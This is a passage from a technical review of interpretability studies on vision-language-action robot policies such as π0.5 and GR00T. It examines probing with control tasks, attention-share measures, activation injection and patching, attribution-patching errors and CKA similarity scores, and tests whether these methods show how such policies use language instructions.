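Jiang and colleagues used probes to test whether the hidden states of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 still encode the new target's identity. For each combination of scene and target (60 in simulation and 36 on the real robots), they ran the model and averaged the hidden states at the instruction's tokens into one vector per layer. They trained a linear probe to predict the target from this vector, and a second probe to predict the scene. Both probes were almost always right on held-out examples, before and after the models were fine-tuned on the robot tasks.

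The result for the target is what one would expect even from a network that does nothing with the instruction. All the instructions have the form "pick up the … and place it in the basket", so before the first layer, the average of the token vectors is

h̄ = (c + e_target) / n

where c is the sum of the vectors for the fixed words, e_target is the sum for the target's name, and n is the number of tokens. The ten targets give ten different points in a space with far more dimensions than that, and a linear probe can easily separate them. Each layer of a transformer adds to the existing vectors instead of replacing them, so the name tends to remain readable at later layers. The probes do rule out one explanation, that the network erases the name. But they do not test whether the network has connected "milk" to the carton on the table.

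The scene probe is a little more informative because an instruction's wording doesn't identify the scene. Each object appears in six of the ten simulated scenes and in all six real ones, so the instruction tokens must contain information from the images.

### Control tasks

This problem is familiar from research on language models. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe reads a property from a network's states or learns it from the probe's training examples. They mainly tested part of speech, with 45 possible labels. For the control task, they gave every word a random label, so that "dog" might always be label 12 and "ran" always label 31. Because the labels are random, the network's states have no reason to encode them, and a probe can only predict them by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Selectivity is the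 probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the control task shows that the second is much better at memorizing. A probe can't memorize the label of a word it has not seen, so the share of test words that also occur in training limits accuracy on the control task.

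This control would give a selectivity of about zero for Jiang and colleagues' target probe. The real task labels every instruction that contains "milk" as "milk". If the control labels those instructions "butter" and shuffles the other names in the same way, it only renames the classes, so the probe would do equally well on both tasks.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the related criticism that control tasks are best solved by pure memorization. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, for example, but a control task always gives it the same label. For robots, this suggests that a probe should have to predict the instructed object's position, since the milk can move but its name never changes.

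*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews other reasons to interpret probe results cautiously. Accuracy means little without a baseline, because probes can recover a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. In a robotics example from *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026), probes that estimated how promising a situation was for the task explained 74% of the variance with π0.5's features, but 56% with an untrained random projection. Belinkov also describes an experiment in which probes could recover a property from models trained on data where it was useless for the task. The name of the target in a LIBERO Object scene is similarly of little use, because the scene already determines the action. In another study that Belinkov reviews, removing a highly decodable property from a language model's states did not necessarily hurt its predictions much.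 To test whether a model uses a property, Belinkov recommends intervening on its states.

### A stricter probe

A stricter test would probe states that did not receive the target's name directly, such as those of the image patches or the action expert. The probe would have to predict the position of the instructed object, with objects placed differently across scenes so that no name always goes with one position. The test should also leave some names out of the probe's training data. If the probe learns from instructions about milk, butter and soup and then finds the ketchup, it can't be relying on a memorized link between a word and a label.

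The states should come from the first camera frame, because later frames often reveal the task. *ReSteer* (2026) found that a linear probe using only visual features from whole episodes could identify a robot's task with 95.8% accuracy.

A useful control would shuffle the labels within each scene, so that the scene alone couldn't explain a difference between the real probe and the control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control with language models. Its probes predict whether copying a state into another run will let the model solve a task, and success depends partly on the state's position in the model's reasoning. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position.

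*Beyond Linear Decodability* uses an image-patch probe to find the instructed object in the first frame, and tests it on 515 instructions in 256 scenes. On OpenWAM, a world action model that mostly ignores new instructions, the probe averaged 51.5%, where 50% is chance. The researchers then trained a copy of the model on scenes that came with several instructions, which raised its success in held-out scenes from 11% to 48%. The probe scored 77.5% on this copy.

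Unlike the probes of instruction tokens, this probe distinguishes a policy that follows instructions from one that doesn't. It also suggests a different explanation for the failure, in which the network retains the word "milk" but only weakly marks the milk in the image. The scores are averages over 30 layers and nine points within each layer, so the original model may mark the target more clearly in a few places. Jiang and colleagues also did not study OpenWAM, and π0.5 may differ from it.

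### The instruction's share of attention

Jiang and colleagues next estimated how much the instruction contributes to the action. In attention, each action token receives a weighted sum of vectors from other tokens. For an action token i and a source token j, the researchers add up everything that i receives from j across all layers and attention heads, which gives a vector e_ij. The share of source j is the length of that vector divided by the total for all sources:

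s_ij = ‖e_ij‖ / Σₖ ‖e_ik‖

For π0.5, instruction tokens made up 26% to 28% of the total on LIBERO, about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0 and 9.7% on the real robot. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 18% to 23%, about 12% and 13.5%, respectively. Jiang and colleagues call the instruction's contribution weak compared with that of the images or the robot's own position.

The instruction can determine what the robot does even when its share is small. Suppose the images contribute the vector (0, 9), the instruction contributes (1, 0) for milk and (−1, 0) for ketchup, and the first number determines whether the arm goes right or left. The instruction's share is only 10%, but it alone determines the arm's direction. The measure can also understate the instruction's influence, because image tokens in π0.5 may already carry information from the text.

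The shares also predict sensitivity poorly. π0.5's share on LIBERO is at least 15 times its share on RoboTwin, yet unrelated sentences cut the model's success by about a third both on RoboTwin's standard tasks and on LIBERO's Spatial suite. Within LIBERO, the share hardly varies, but the loss ranges from 15% on the Long suite to 88% on the Goal suite.

In one example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce in the image, and the robot still reached for it. This fits a failure to connect the name to the right object, but it is only one case, and the two names share the word "sauce".

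### Scene variance and target variance

Fine-tuning on robot tasks changed how π0.5 organizes its instruction states. In two-dimensional maps of these states, combinations with the same target clustered together before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the middle-layer states clustered by scene instead.

To quantify the change, Jiang and colleagues used a form of matrix factorization. It approximates each state vector, from both before and after fine-tuning, as a weighted sum of the same 12 patterns, with no negative weights. For each pattern, they then measured how well the scene and the target predict its weight. R²_S is the share of variance that the scene explains, R²_T is the share that the target explains, and R²_ST is the share that both explain together. The part that only one of them can explain is:

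U_scene = R²_ST − R²_T

U_target = R²_ST − R²_S

If the scene explained 30% of a pattern's variance, the target 70%, and both together 90%, U_scene would be 20% and U_target 60%. The remaining 10 percentage points of the 90% could belong to either. This overlap can arise because each simulated scene has only six of the ten targets, so knowing the scene or the target narrows down the other.

After fine-tuning, U_scene was higher and U_target was lower for all 12 patterns at every analyzed layer from the second onward. This is the most consistent internal result, and it fits a policy that has learned to act on the scene. It is also compatible with the probes' perfect accuracy, since a probe can detect a small but clean signal.

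However, the target's share of the variance can fall while its signal stays equally strong. If the target accounts for 4 units of variance and the scene for 1, the target's share is 80%. If fine-tuning raises the scene's variance to 16 and leaves the target's at 4, the target's share falls to 20%. A policy that follows instructions also needs information about the scene, so it might show the same shift. Comparing π0.5 with a version trained to follow new instructions would show whether the shift is related to the failure.

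### From correlation to intervention

Jiang and colleagues say that their findings describe the failure "without establishing a causal mechanism". They changed the instruction and observed the states and the behaviour, but never changed a state to see whether the behaviour changed too. Their results therefore fit several explanations. The network might encode the right object too weakly, encode the wrong one, or encode the right one in a form that later layers do not use.

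*Beyond Linear Decodability* tests the first explanation in OpenWAM. It proposes that two signals compete in the image patches. A prior signal P marks the object that the robot usually handles in the scene, and an instruction signal I marks the object it has been asked for. If v is the part of a patch's state that depends only on appearance, and the robot's habit is to take the ketchup, the states are:

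| Instruction | Milk patches | Ketchup patches |
|---|---|---|
| "Pick up the milk" | v_milk + I | v_ketchup + P |
| "Pick up the ketchup" | v_milk | v_ketchup + P + I |

Subtracting the ketchup patches from the milk patches gives v_milk − v_ketchup − P + I in the first row and v_milk − v_ketchup − P − I in the second. Half the difference between these results is the instruction signal, I, and half their sum is the part that does not depend on the instruction. At one layer of OpenWAM, the average instruction signal had a length of 3.4, compared with 26.1 for the other part.

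The researchers then added 32 times I to the patches of the instructed object, without retraining the model. On the LIBERO-CF tasks that involve picking up an object, success rose from 3.8% to 53.0%, and the share of trials in which the gripper touched the right object rose from 7.0% to 80.0%. Shifting the prior signal from the usual object to the instructed one worked about as well, with 50.8% success.

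This is causal evidence that later layers use these signals to choose a target, which none of Jiang and colleagues' measures could provide. It also supports the idea that the instruction signal is present but too weak, because the signal the researchers strengthened came from the network's own response to the instruction. But a signal 32 times its normal strength is far outside what the network usually processes. The researchers also chose which patches to strengthen, so the intervention gave the network the correct object's location.

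## Copying internal states from one robot task into another

The intervention on OpenWAM strengthened a single signal inside the network. Another kind copies whole hidden states from one task into another and lets the policy continue from them. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang did this with five VLAs, as part of a study of more than 420,000 simulated episodes. When π0.5 received states from another task, it moved as it had in that task in 99.6% of episodes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the copied states came from the last two layers before the action. A less prominent experiment in the same paper is more informative about language. It restored the effect of a missing instruction inside the vision-language model, and the robot then often did the right task in four of the five VLAs.

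### Activation injection

Grant and colleagues call their method activation injection. It extends activation patching from a single output to a whole episode. The policy first completes task A, and the researchers record its hidden states H at every time step t. They then put the policy in the scene of task B, and at every step they overwrite its states at the chosen layers ℓ with the recorded ones:

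H(B, t, ℓ) ← H(A, t, ℓ)

In the main experiment with π0.5, the researchers overwrote the vectors of all 50 action tokens at layers 16 and 17, the last two of the action expert's 18 layers (numbered from 0). The network computed everything else as usual, and the image and text tokens still came from the current episode.

The experiment was meant to test whether the copied states contain a general idea of picking something up or a path through space. Suppose the states are copied from task A, which moves a soup can on the left, into task B, which moves a box of butter on the right. If they contain the general idea, the policy could combine it with the camera image and reach for the butter. If they contain a path, the arm should go left, even if nothing is there.

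### The override rate

To score the result, the researchers compare the action under injection, â, with the actions from unmodified runs of the two tasks:

Δ = cos(â, a_A) − cos(â, a_B)

A positive Δ means that the robot moves more in the direction of task A. The override rate excludes near-ties, where Δ lies between −0.05 and 0.05, and is the share of the remaining cases with Δ above 0.05. If 60 of 100 cases are near-ties, 39 favor task A and 1 favors task B, the override rate is 39/40, or 97.5%, although only 39% of all cases favor task A. The paper therefore also reports the share of all cases, including near-ties, with Δ above zero. The table gives percentages.

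| Model | Override rate without near-ties | Override rate with ties | Share of near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 0.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4 | 77.9 | 20.9 |
| X-VLA | 99.8 | 39.5 | 60.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| SmolVLA | 52.1 | 52.1 | 0.0 |

Ties do not affect the π0.5 figure, which covers 1,968 episodes, but they completely change the result for X-VLA. The 99.8% figure for X-VLA comes from an earlier version of *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. Ties cannot explain the drop for GR00T N1.5, since they make up only 5.6% of its comparisons. The lower GR00T figure also uses a different measure, the direction of gripper movement, and 180 episodes instead of 270. The measured effect of injection on GR00T therefore depends mostly on the choice of measure.

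Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's low rate to its architecture, in which layers that take input from the vision-language model alternate with layers that do not. But their intervention was also weaker on SmolVLA because, for technical reasons, it replaced only part of what each layer adds to the state and left the rest of task B's state in place.

Moving in roughly the right direction is often enough to count as an override, so a high override rate does not mean that the robot carried out task A's movement from start to finish. For 338 episodes with π0.5, the researchers also compared the gripper's whole path with the paths of the two tasks, allowing for differences in speed. The path was closer to task A's in 87.0% of episodes, compared with 98.5% when they scored the same episodes by direction. In another test with 54 episodes, the override rate was still 87.0% when they injected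 the recorded states in random order, down from 100% in the original order.

### Injection into the last layers is close to playback

π0.5's result follows almost directly from flow matching, which turns random noise x₀ into an action in ten predicted steps. The state of the last layer determines the direction of each step, so overwriting that state ten times replaces all ten directions with those of task A. In task A, the steps led from the noise x₀(A) to the action a(A), which means that they add up to a(A) − x₀(A). Starting from the noise of the new run, they lead to:

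a_injected = x₀(B) + a(A) − x₀(A)

Suppose that one number in task A's action was 0.3 and its noise was −0.1, so the steps added 0.4. Injecting those steps into a new run gives 0.6 if the new noise is 0.2, and exactly 0.3 if the run reuses the old noise. Grant and colleagues confirmed in simulation that with the same noise, the injected policy reproduces task A's action exactly. Task B's scene and instruction then cannot affect the action, and the injection amounts to playing back recorded commands.

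The paper describes the injected states as a "coordinate-bound motor program" and uses them to explain why VLAs fail when someone moves an object. The experiment does not support this explanation. Even a policy that locates the named object and works out how to reach it has to encode the resulting movement in its last layer, so copying that layer into another scene would also send the arm to the old place. A follow-up test has the same problem. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 10%, 30% and 100% of the demonstrations and got an override in 54 of 54 episodes each time. They concluded that the effect does not depend on the amount of data, but replacing the output layer's input should have this effect in any competent policy.

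Most of the simulated runs did not reuse the noise from the recorded run. In two draws, this mismatch produced errors of 2.18 and 3.73 in an action vector with a length of 1.03. It may also explain a result from an experiment that mixed the recorded states with the policy's own. The actions resembled task A's most closely when the recorded states had a weight of one half (cosine similarity 0.71) rather than full weight (0.55). At half weight, the network can still partly correct for the noise. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026), a later patching study, avoids the problem by using the same noise in both runs.

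### The test on a physical arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the injection on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, this time adding a control that injected random vectors of the same size. They had fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, and it completed 76% of 210 ordinary trials. For two of the tasks, they gave the robot the instruction for one and injected the states from the other. The robot did the injected task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. In all 26 runs in the second direction, the robot began by reaching for the injected task's target, but it sometimes failed to grasp it because the target was a soft toy. Without injection, or with the random vectors, the robot never did the other task.

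Next, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the recorded position and closed its gripper on empty space. If another block was at that position, the arm picked up that block. When two blocks had swapped places, the arm stacked them smoothly but in the wrong color order.

This is what we would expect from playback. When the researchers gave the robot the ordinary instruction for the same task, without injection, it reached the displaced object. π0.5 could therefore adjust to the new position, so the fixed coordinates came from the recording.

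Behavioral tests better indicate how much the policy itself relies on memorized locations. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, π0.5 received its usual instruction in LIBERO scenes where the target had swapped places with another object. It usually went to the old location, but in 42 of 200 episodes it reached the moved object, which it could not have done by only replaying stored paths.

### Are the injected states too unnatural?

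A common objection to patching is that it puts a network into states it would never reach by itself, so the resulting behavior may be an artifact. The researchers found that the injected states were indeed unusual. They measured how far states lay from the normal range using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much states ordinarily vary in each direction. At layer 16, the average distance was 46.9 for injected states and 18.0 for natural ones. When the normal range included states from the injected tasks, the gap narrowed to 32.9 versus 20.0. A policy in such an unusual state might fall back on a familiar movement that happens to look like task A.

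Grant and colleagues reply with three observations. When they injected random vectors of the same length, which are at least as far from normal, task A's direction won in 45.5% of 200 episodes, about what chance would give. In an analysis of the robot's displacement, its path was also closer to task A's than to task B's. On the physical arm, random vectors produced incoherent movement instead of a familiar task.

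These three checks are convincing evidence that the content of the copied states, rather than disturbance alone, determines the movement. But copying the finished action from one run to another would also pass all three, so they don't show whether the states contain anything more abstract than the movement.

### Empty and negated instructions

The paper also tests the effect of language more directly, by changing the instruction and leaving the network unchanged. The table gives success rates (%) on LIBERO with the correct instruction and with an empty one.

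| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Correct | 92.8 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| π0.5 | Empty | 55.0 | 31.6 | 5.8 | 56.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Correct | 92.4 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 91.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Empty | 58.0 | 96.0 | 12.0 | not reported |
| X-VLA | Correct | 95.6 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 87.6 |
| X-VLA | Empty | 48.0 | 60.0 | 10.0 | 28.0 |

Without the instruction text, all three models fall to about the level of a blind guess on the Goal suite, where ten tasks share a scene. On the Object suite, where the scene identifies the task, OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs the text, but π0.5 loses almost two thirds of its successes without it. Some of that loss may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. *When Vision Overrides Language* found a smaller loss.

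These figures matter because the claims about language in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* have become weaker over time. An early abstract, based on three models, stated that "vision completely dominates". In June 2026, the project page still had the heading "Language is ignored despite internal distinction". A version submitted to NeurIPS limited the claim to scenes that reveal the task, but its table listed 0.0% success for π0.5 on every suite when the instruction was empty, which is hard to reconcile with ignoring language. The current version claims that four of the five VLAs give the instruction less weight than vision when the scene reveals the goal. Papers that cite the work as proof that VLAs ignore language are citing a claim that has since been revised.

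The pattern across suites fits the idea that training makes a policy use an instruction only as far as it adds information. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports the same pattern, but also an exception. In one experiment, a policy was fine-tuned on images with a colored square in one corner, and the color always identified the task. The policy could have learned to rely on the square alone, but when the square and the text conflicted, it followed the text in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. The paper's proposed explanation is that the pretrained model could already use the instruction to fit the data, so training gave it no incentive to learn the new cue. Whether a policy learns a visual shortcut may therefore depend on which source of information it learns to use first, as well as on what the scene reveals.

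Grant and colleagues also told π0.5 not to do a task ("Don't pick up …"), and it did the task in 96.7% of 30 runs. That is a higher success rate than it had on any suite with an empty instruction, so the words after "don't" seem to have helped it do the prohibited task. This is not very surprising, since demonstrations show a robot doing things and do little to teach it what a prohibition means. π0.5 probably treats the sentence as a cue for a familiar task, rather than ignoring or understanding it.

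A linear probe on layer 17 could still identify the type of instruction, such as correct, empty or negated, with 99.3% accuracy, though the wording alone may explain this. Together with the negation test, this result clearly shows that a distinction can be decodable without leading to the right behavior, since the state differs when the sentence contains "don't" but the robot performs the action anyway.

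The researchers also swapped the names of objects and found no significant effect on where the gripper ended up. They infer that π0.5 needs a name to start moving but does not use it to decide where to go. But final position is a poor measure for the Object suite, because every task there ends at the basket, whichever object the robot fetched. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* recorded where the gripper first closed. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, π0.5 mostly went to where that object had been in training. This was often the wrong place, but the name did affect the destination.

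Grant and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions were very basic. They suggest testing sentences that relate several objects, such as "Pick up the red cup and put it behind the blue bowl", and scenes with several plausible targets.

### Restoring a task without its instruction

The paper proposes that in models with separate parts, the vision-language model selects the goal and the action expert produces the movement. One piece of evidence is that injecting another task's states into the action expert sends the robot to the wrong place, while injecting them into the vision-language model leaves the robot without a committed movement. The second result is weak evidence, because the robot might also stall if the injection damaged the network.

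In another experiment, which gives stronger evidence, the researchers gave π0.5 an empty instruction and injected vision-language states recorded with the correct one. Success rose from 6% to 80% on the Goal suite and from 22% to 70% on the Object suite, with 50 episodes in each condition. This is better evidence that the vision-language states carry the instruction in a form the action expert can use than that visual context dominates, as the paper concludes, because the robot could already see the scene in the empty run and lacked only the instruction.

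The clearest test replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words of the same length. The researchers recorded the vision-language model's states under the true instruction and under the filler, then edited the filler states at a single layer to bring them closer to those under the true instruction. In π0.5 and SmolVLA, they replaced the states at the instruction's positions with their averages under the true instruction. In the other three models, they added the average difference between the two sets of states at each position. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the robot completed the chosen task.

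| Input and edit | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 93 | 92 | 96 | 91 | 100 |
| Filler, no edit | 8 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 20 |
| Filler, edit for the chosen task | 91 | 88 | 56 | 93 | 27 |
| Filler, random edit | 4 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Filler, edit for another task | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scene did not indicate which of the ten Goal tasks π0.5 should do. Different edits led to different tasks, and the researchers could predict which. This is evidence that π0.5 uses the edited information to choose its actions, which decodability alone would not show. The robot also completed the task with movements it generated from the live camera images, whereas the injected expert states had dictated the movements.

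Replacing every instruction state at an early layer is close to giving the model its instruction back, so a second edit on π0.5 is stronger evidence. The researchers averaged the difference over all positions and added the same resulting direction to every instruction token. The robot completed 113 of 150 episodes (75%), so a single direction contains much of the information that selects the task. The same kind of edit never worked in SmolVLA, because the information differs from one position to the next. In X-VLA, the edit also had to cover the image tokens, because the encoder spreads the instruction into them.

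In contrast, copying part of the internal state of π0.5's action expert between tasks did not redirect the robot. The researchers found 20 of the 1,024 numbers in the expert's layer-17 state that could together distinguish four tasks with 72% accuracy. After they copied these numbers from one task into another, the robot still completed its original task in every run for three of five task pairs and in 67% of runs for a fourth. Twenty numbers may have been too few to matter, because copying 15 numbers related to movement had just as little effect.

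OpenVLA-OFT is the exception in the table. It processes images and text in one network without a separate expert, and the edit barely helped. *STAGE* (2026) reports a similar result for the original OpenVLA. The researchers copied layer-16 states between 100 pairs of instructions with different targets, which moved the action toward the new target in only 37% of cases. They caution that this preliminary check does not prove that the states have no causal effect on the model's actions. Editing a single layer may have little effect if later layers can read the original instruction again from other tokens.

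The successful edits were also made under easy conditions, since the filler words did not specify a different task. The researchers did not test whether an edit for one task can override a real instruction for another. They computed each edit from runs of the same task in the same scene, so it restored behavior the policy could already produce. Because all ten Goal tasks were part of π0.5's training, the experiment also does not show that the policy could find the milk in a scene where it had only ever fetched the ketchup.

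## Locating where the instruction changes a robot's computation

Editing the states of π0.5's vision-language model can determine which task the robot does, so the instruction must affect the action expert somewhere. To find where, Wulff and Cangelosi altered instructions and measured how much each layer contributed to the change in the predicted action. Reversing directions, such as replacing "left" with "right", had some of the largest effects in both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Naming an object that was not in the scene had little effect. The study is perhaps most useful for showing that a fast approximation to activation patching failed in π0.5 and that a standard similarity score barely changed when directions were reversed in GR00T N1.7.

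### Five ways to alter an instruction

Wulff and Cangelosi used versions of the two models fine-tuned on LIBERO's Long suite. They drew 10,000 time steps at random from 378 demonstrations of the suite's ten tasks. At each step, the model received the camera images, the robot's position and either the original instruction or an altered one.

| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| Synonym | "mug" becomes "cup" |
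| More general word | "mug" becomes "drinking vessel" |
| Reversed direction | "the left plate" becomes "the right plate" |
| Absent object | "mug" becomes "umbrella" |
| Empty string | no instruction |

The alterations are not entirely comparable. Only instructions with a direction word could have their direction reversed, so those results come from a different set of tasks than the rest. Some of the synonyms also name a different object, such as "kiln" for "stove".

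The choice of suite matters too. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), removing the instruction clearly hurt the OpenVLA-OFT policy only on the Long suite. But Jiang and colleagues found that unrelated sentences hurt π0.5 less on Long than on the other three suites. Results from Long may not hold for the other suites, and the bias from testing only on Long could differ between models.

### Activation patching and its approximation

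The measure of behaviour is the flow-matching error M, the squared difference between the direction the action expert predicts and the direction that leads to the demonstrated action. Wulff and Cangelosi ran each model once with the original instruction and stored the state a_clean at every layer. They then ran it with the altered instruction, which gives the state a_altered, and put the original state back at one layer ℓ:

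exact effect(ℓ) = M(a_altered ← a_clean) − M(a_altered)

If the error is 0.5 with the altered instruction and 0.3 after the replacement, that layer's effect is −0.2. A large effect means the layer carries information that matters for the action.

Exact patching needs another run of the network for every layer. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass:

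estimated effect(ℓ) = (a_clean − a_altered) · ∇M(a_altered)

The gradient ∇M gives the rate at which the error changes with each number in the state. Multiplying it by the difference between the two states assumes that this rate stays constant from one state to the other.

A made-up network shows when that assumption fails. Its state is a single number a, and its output is a when a is positive and 0 otherwise. The demonstrated value is 1, so the error is (output − 1)².

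| a_altered | a_clean | Exact effect | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | +0.75 | −1.5 |

The estimate is accurate when the original and altered states are close. In the second row, the altered state is in the flat region below zero, where a small change has no effect, so the estimate misses the effect completely. In the third row, the original state overshoots the target, and the estimate has the wrong sign.

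Both problems also occur in language models. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) showed that attribution patching overlooks important components when the network starts from a flat region, and can also overlook them when two effects nearly cancel. For example, if a state raises the error by 1.0 through one route and lowers it by 0.9 through another, underestimating the first effect by 10% hides the net effect of 0.1.

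Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors on 14 combinations of language model and task. For the five most important components, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of the true effects. They proposed adding the next term of the Taylor series, ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the difference between the two states and H contains the second derivatives of the measure. This term corrects the estimate exactly in the third row of the table, where it is 2.25, but doesn't help in the second row, where it is zero. The correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations but more than doubled it in the other.

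### Where the effects fall

Attribution patching showed that reversing a direction in the instruction had a much larger effect than changing an object's name in both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The effects peaked at layer 1 of π0.5's action expert and at layers 3, 5 and 7 of GR00T N1.7's. Changing a verb had a slightly larger effect than changing a noun in π0.5, while the reverse was true in GR00T N1.7. In GR00T N1.7, naming an object that wasn't in the scene had almost the same effect as using a synonym or a more general word. So the model's computation changed when the noun changed, but whether the new noun fitted the scene mattered little. This agrees with the random-noun tests, in which robots mostly carried on with the usual task.

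The effects in GR00T N1.7 were concentrated in roughly the first ten of its 32 layers and rose and fell from one layer to the next. Only some of its layers can read text, and one of the peaks comes at layer 5, just after one of those layers. In π0.5, which doesn't have this restriction, the effects were strongest in the earliest layers, around layer 6, and after layer 12. Wulff and Cangelosi treat the link between architecture and where the effects occur as a hypothesis because the models also differ in other ways.

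They then checked some layers with exact patching. In GR00T N1.7, estimated and exact effects had a correlation of 0.946, so the estimated pattern for that model is credible. In π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero. For reversed directions at layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects were negative and at least 38 times as large in magnitude. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the correlation only to 0.097, so they do not fully explain the poor agreement.

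Exact patching still found large effects in π0.5's early layers, but the detailed map from attribution patching is not reliable for this model. The meaning of an effect's sign is also unclear in both models. By the paper's formula, a negative effect means that restoring the original state reduced the error, but in the paper's discussion of the last layers, a negative effect is taken to mean that the altered instruction helped.

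Zhang and Wang offer one possible explanation for the poor estimates. In their language models, most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the new state, and more of the network comes after an early layer than a late one. Wulff and Cangelosi likewise found the largest discrepancies in π0.5's early layers.

The approximation may not be necessary for a network this small. Exact patching of all 18 layers of π0.5's action expert, for five alterations of each of 10,000 steps, would take at most 900,000 extra runs. For comparison, *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* reports more than 775,000 patching interventions across three robot policies.

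An option that takes less computation is to use some exact measurements to correct the remaining estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) did this with language models that complete factual statements, and cut the error in the estimates of components' average effects by 75% to 79%. The method works because the error in a component's estimate tends to recur from prompt to prompt. It is not yet known whether errors recur in the same way in robot policies.

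### What a similarity score can miss

Wulff and Cangelosi also measured how much the states themselves changed, using centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare networks. It does not compare the two sets of states number by number. It makes a table for each set that shows how similar every pair of inputs is, and then compares the two tables. If X and Y hold the two sets of states, with one row per input and the average of each column subtracted, the usual version is:

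CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two patterns of similarity are the same apart from overall scale. Rotating or mirroring all the states doesn't change the score, because it doesn't change any pairwise similarity.

In GR00T N1.7, CKA fell least for synonyms and most for the empty string. Reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right", hardly changed CKA but had some of the largest effects on the action. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the two words have similar vectors because they occur in similar contexts, so a small change in the state has a large effect on the output.

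By definition, CKA can also be high even if the change in the state is not small. Suppose the first number in a state codes the direction, 1 for left and −1 for right, and the second codes the scene. Four steps have the states (1, 3), (−1, 3), (1, −3) and (−1, −3). Reversing every instruction flips the sign of the first number. This mirrors the states, and CKA ignores mirroring, so it is exactly 1 even if the first number alone decides which way the arm goes. CKA is also 1 if all the sampled instructions say "left", because reversing them shifts every state by the same amount, and subtracting the averages removes the shift.

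CKA can be high even when the states contain no information about the instruction. Setting the first number to 0 in all four states gives a CKA of 0.994, because the scene accounts for most of the variation. Wulff and Cangelosi found that π0.5's CKA stayed high under most alterations, which they take as support for Grant, Zhao and Wang's earlier claim that such policies are effectively vision-only. A high score is weak support for that claim, since the images are identical in both runs and could alone keep the score high.

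Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give an example of this problem in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They compared the first layers of two image networks whose weights they had scrambled with random noise, and CKA was 0.99. For a trained network and a fine-tuned copy of it, CKA was only 0.95. Similar pictures produce similar states in almost any network, which raises the score. After the researchers removed the part of each table that the similarity of the pictures could predict, the score was 0.43 for the scrambled networks and 0.72 for the trained network and its copy.

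### Comparing with the action the new instruction calls for

The main limit of Wulff and Cangelosi's study, which they acknowledge, is that they always compare the output with the original demonstration. Like the squared difference in Jiang and colleagues' action lens, the resulting error does not show whether the arm moved toward what the new instruction specified. A policy that follows the new instruction can therefore get the same score as one whose behavior is merely disrupted by it.

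The error may also understate the influence of language, because the noisy input in standard flow matching already contains part of the demonstrated action.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* avoids the ambiguity by defining where the arm should go. It first records the path τ_o that the policy predicts for one object, and the path τ_ref that it predicts in the same scene for the other object. After patching, the path is τ_patch, and the score is:

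E = (τ_patch − τ_o) · (τ_ref − τ_o) / ‖τ_ref − τ_o‖²

If the reference path leads 20 cm further to the right and the patched path moves 14 cm in that direction, E is 0.7. If the patched path moves 14 cm upward instead, E is 0.

The researchers patched, or replaced, what the action expert reads from the vision-language model. In π0.5, patching at the best single layer gave a score above 0.35, and patching at three neighbouring layers gave more than 0.7. For the MolmoBot policy, the scores were above 0.5 with one layer and close to 0.7 with three. These scores average two kinds of test, one that changes the requested object and one that swaps the objects' positions under the same instruction, so they do not measure the effect of language alone.

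Patching inside the vision-language model showed that the state at the object's name, in the early and middle layers, determined which object the policy selected. Later text positions carried information about where to reach, as did the image positions in π0.5.

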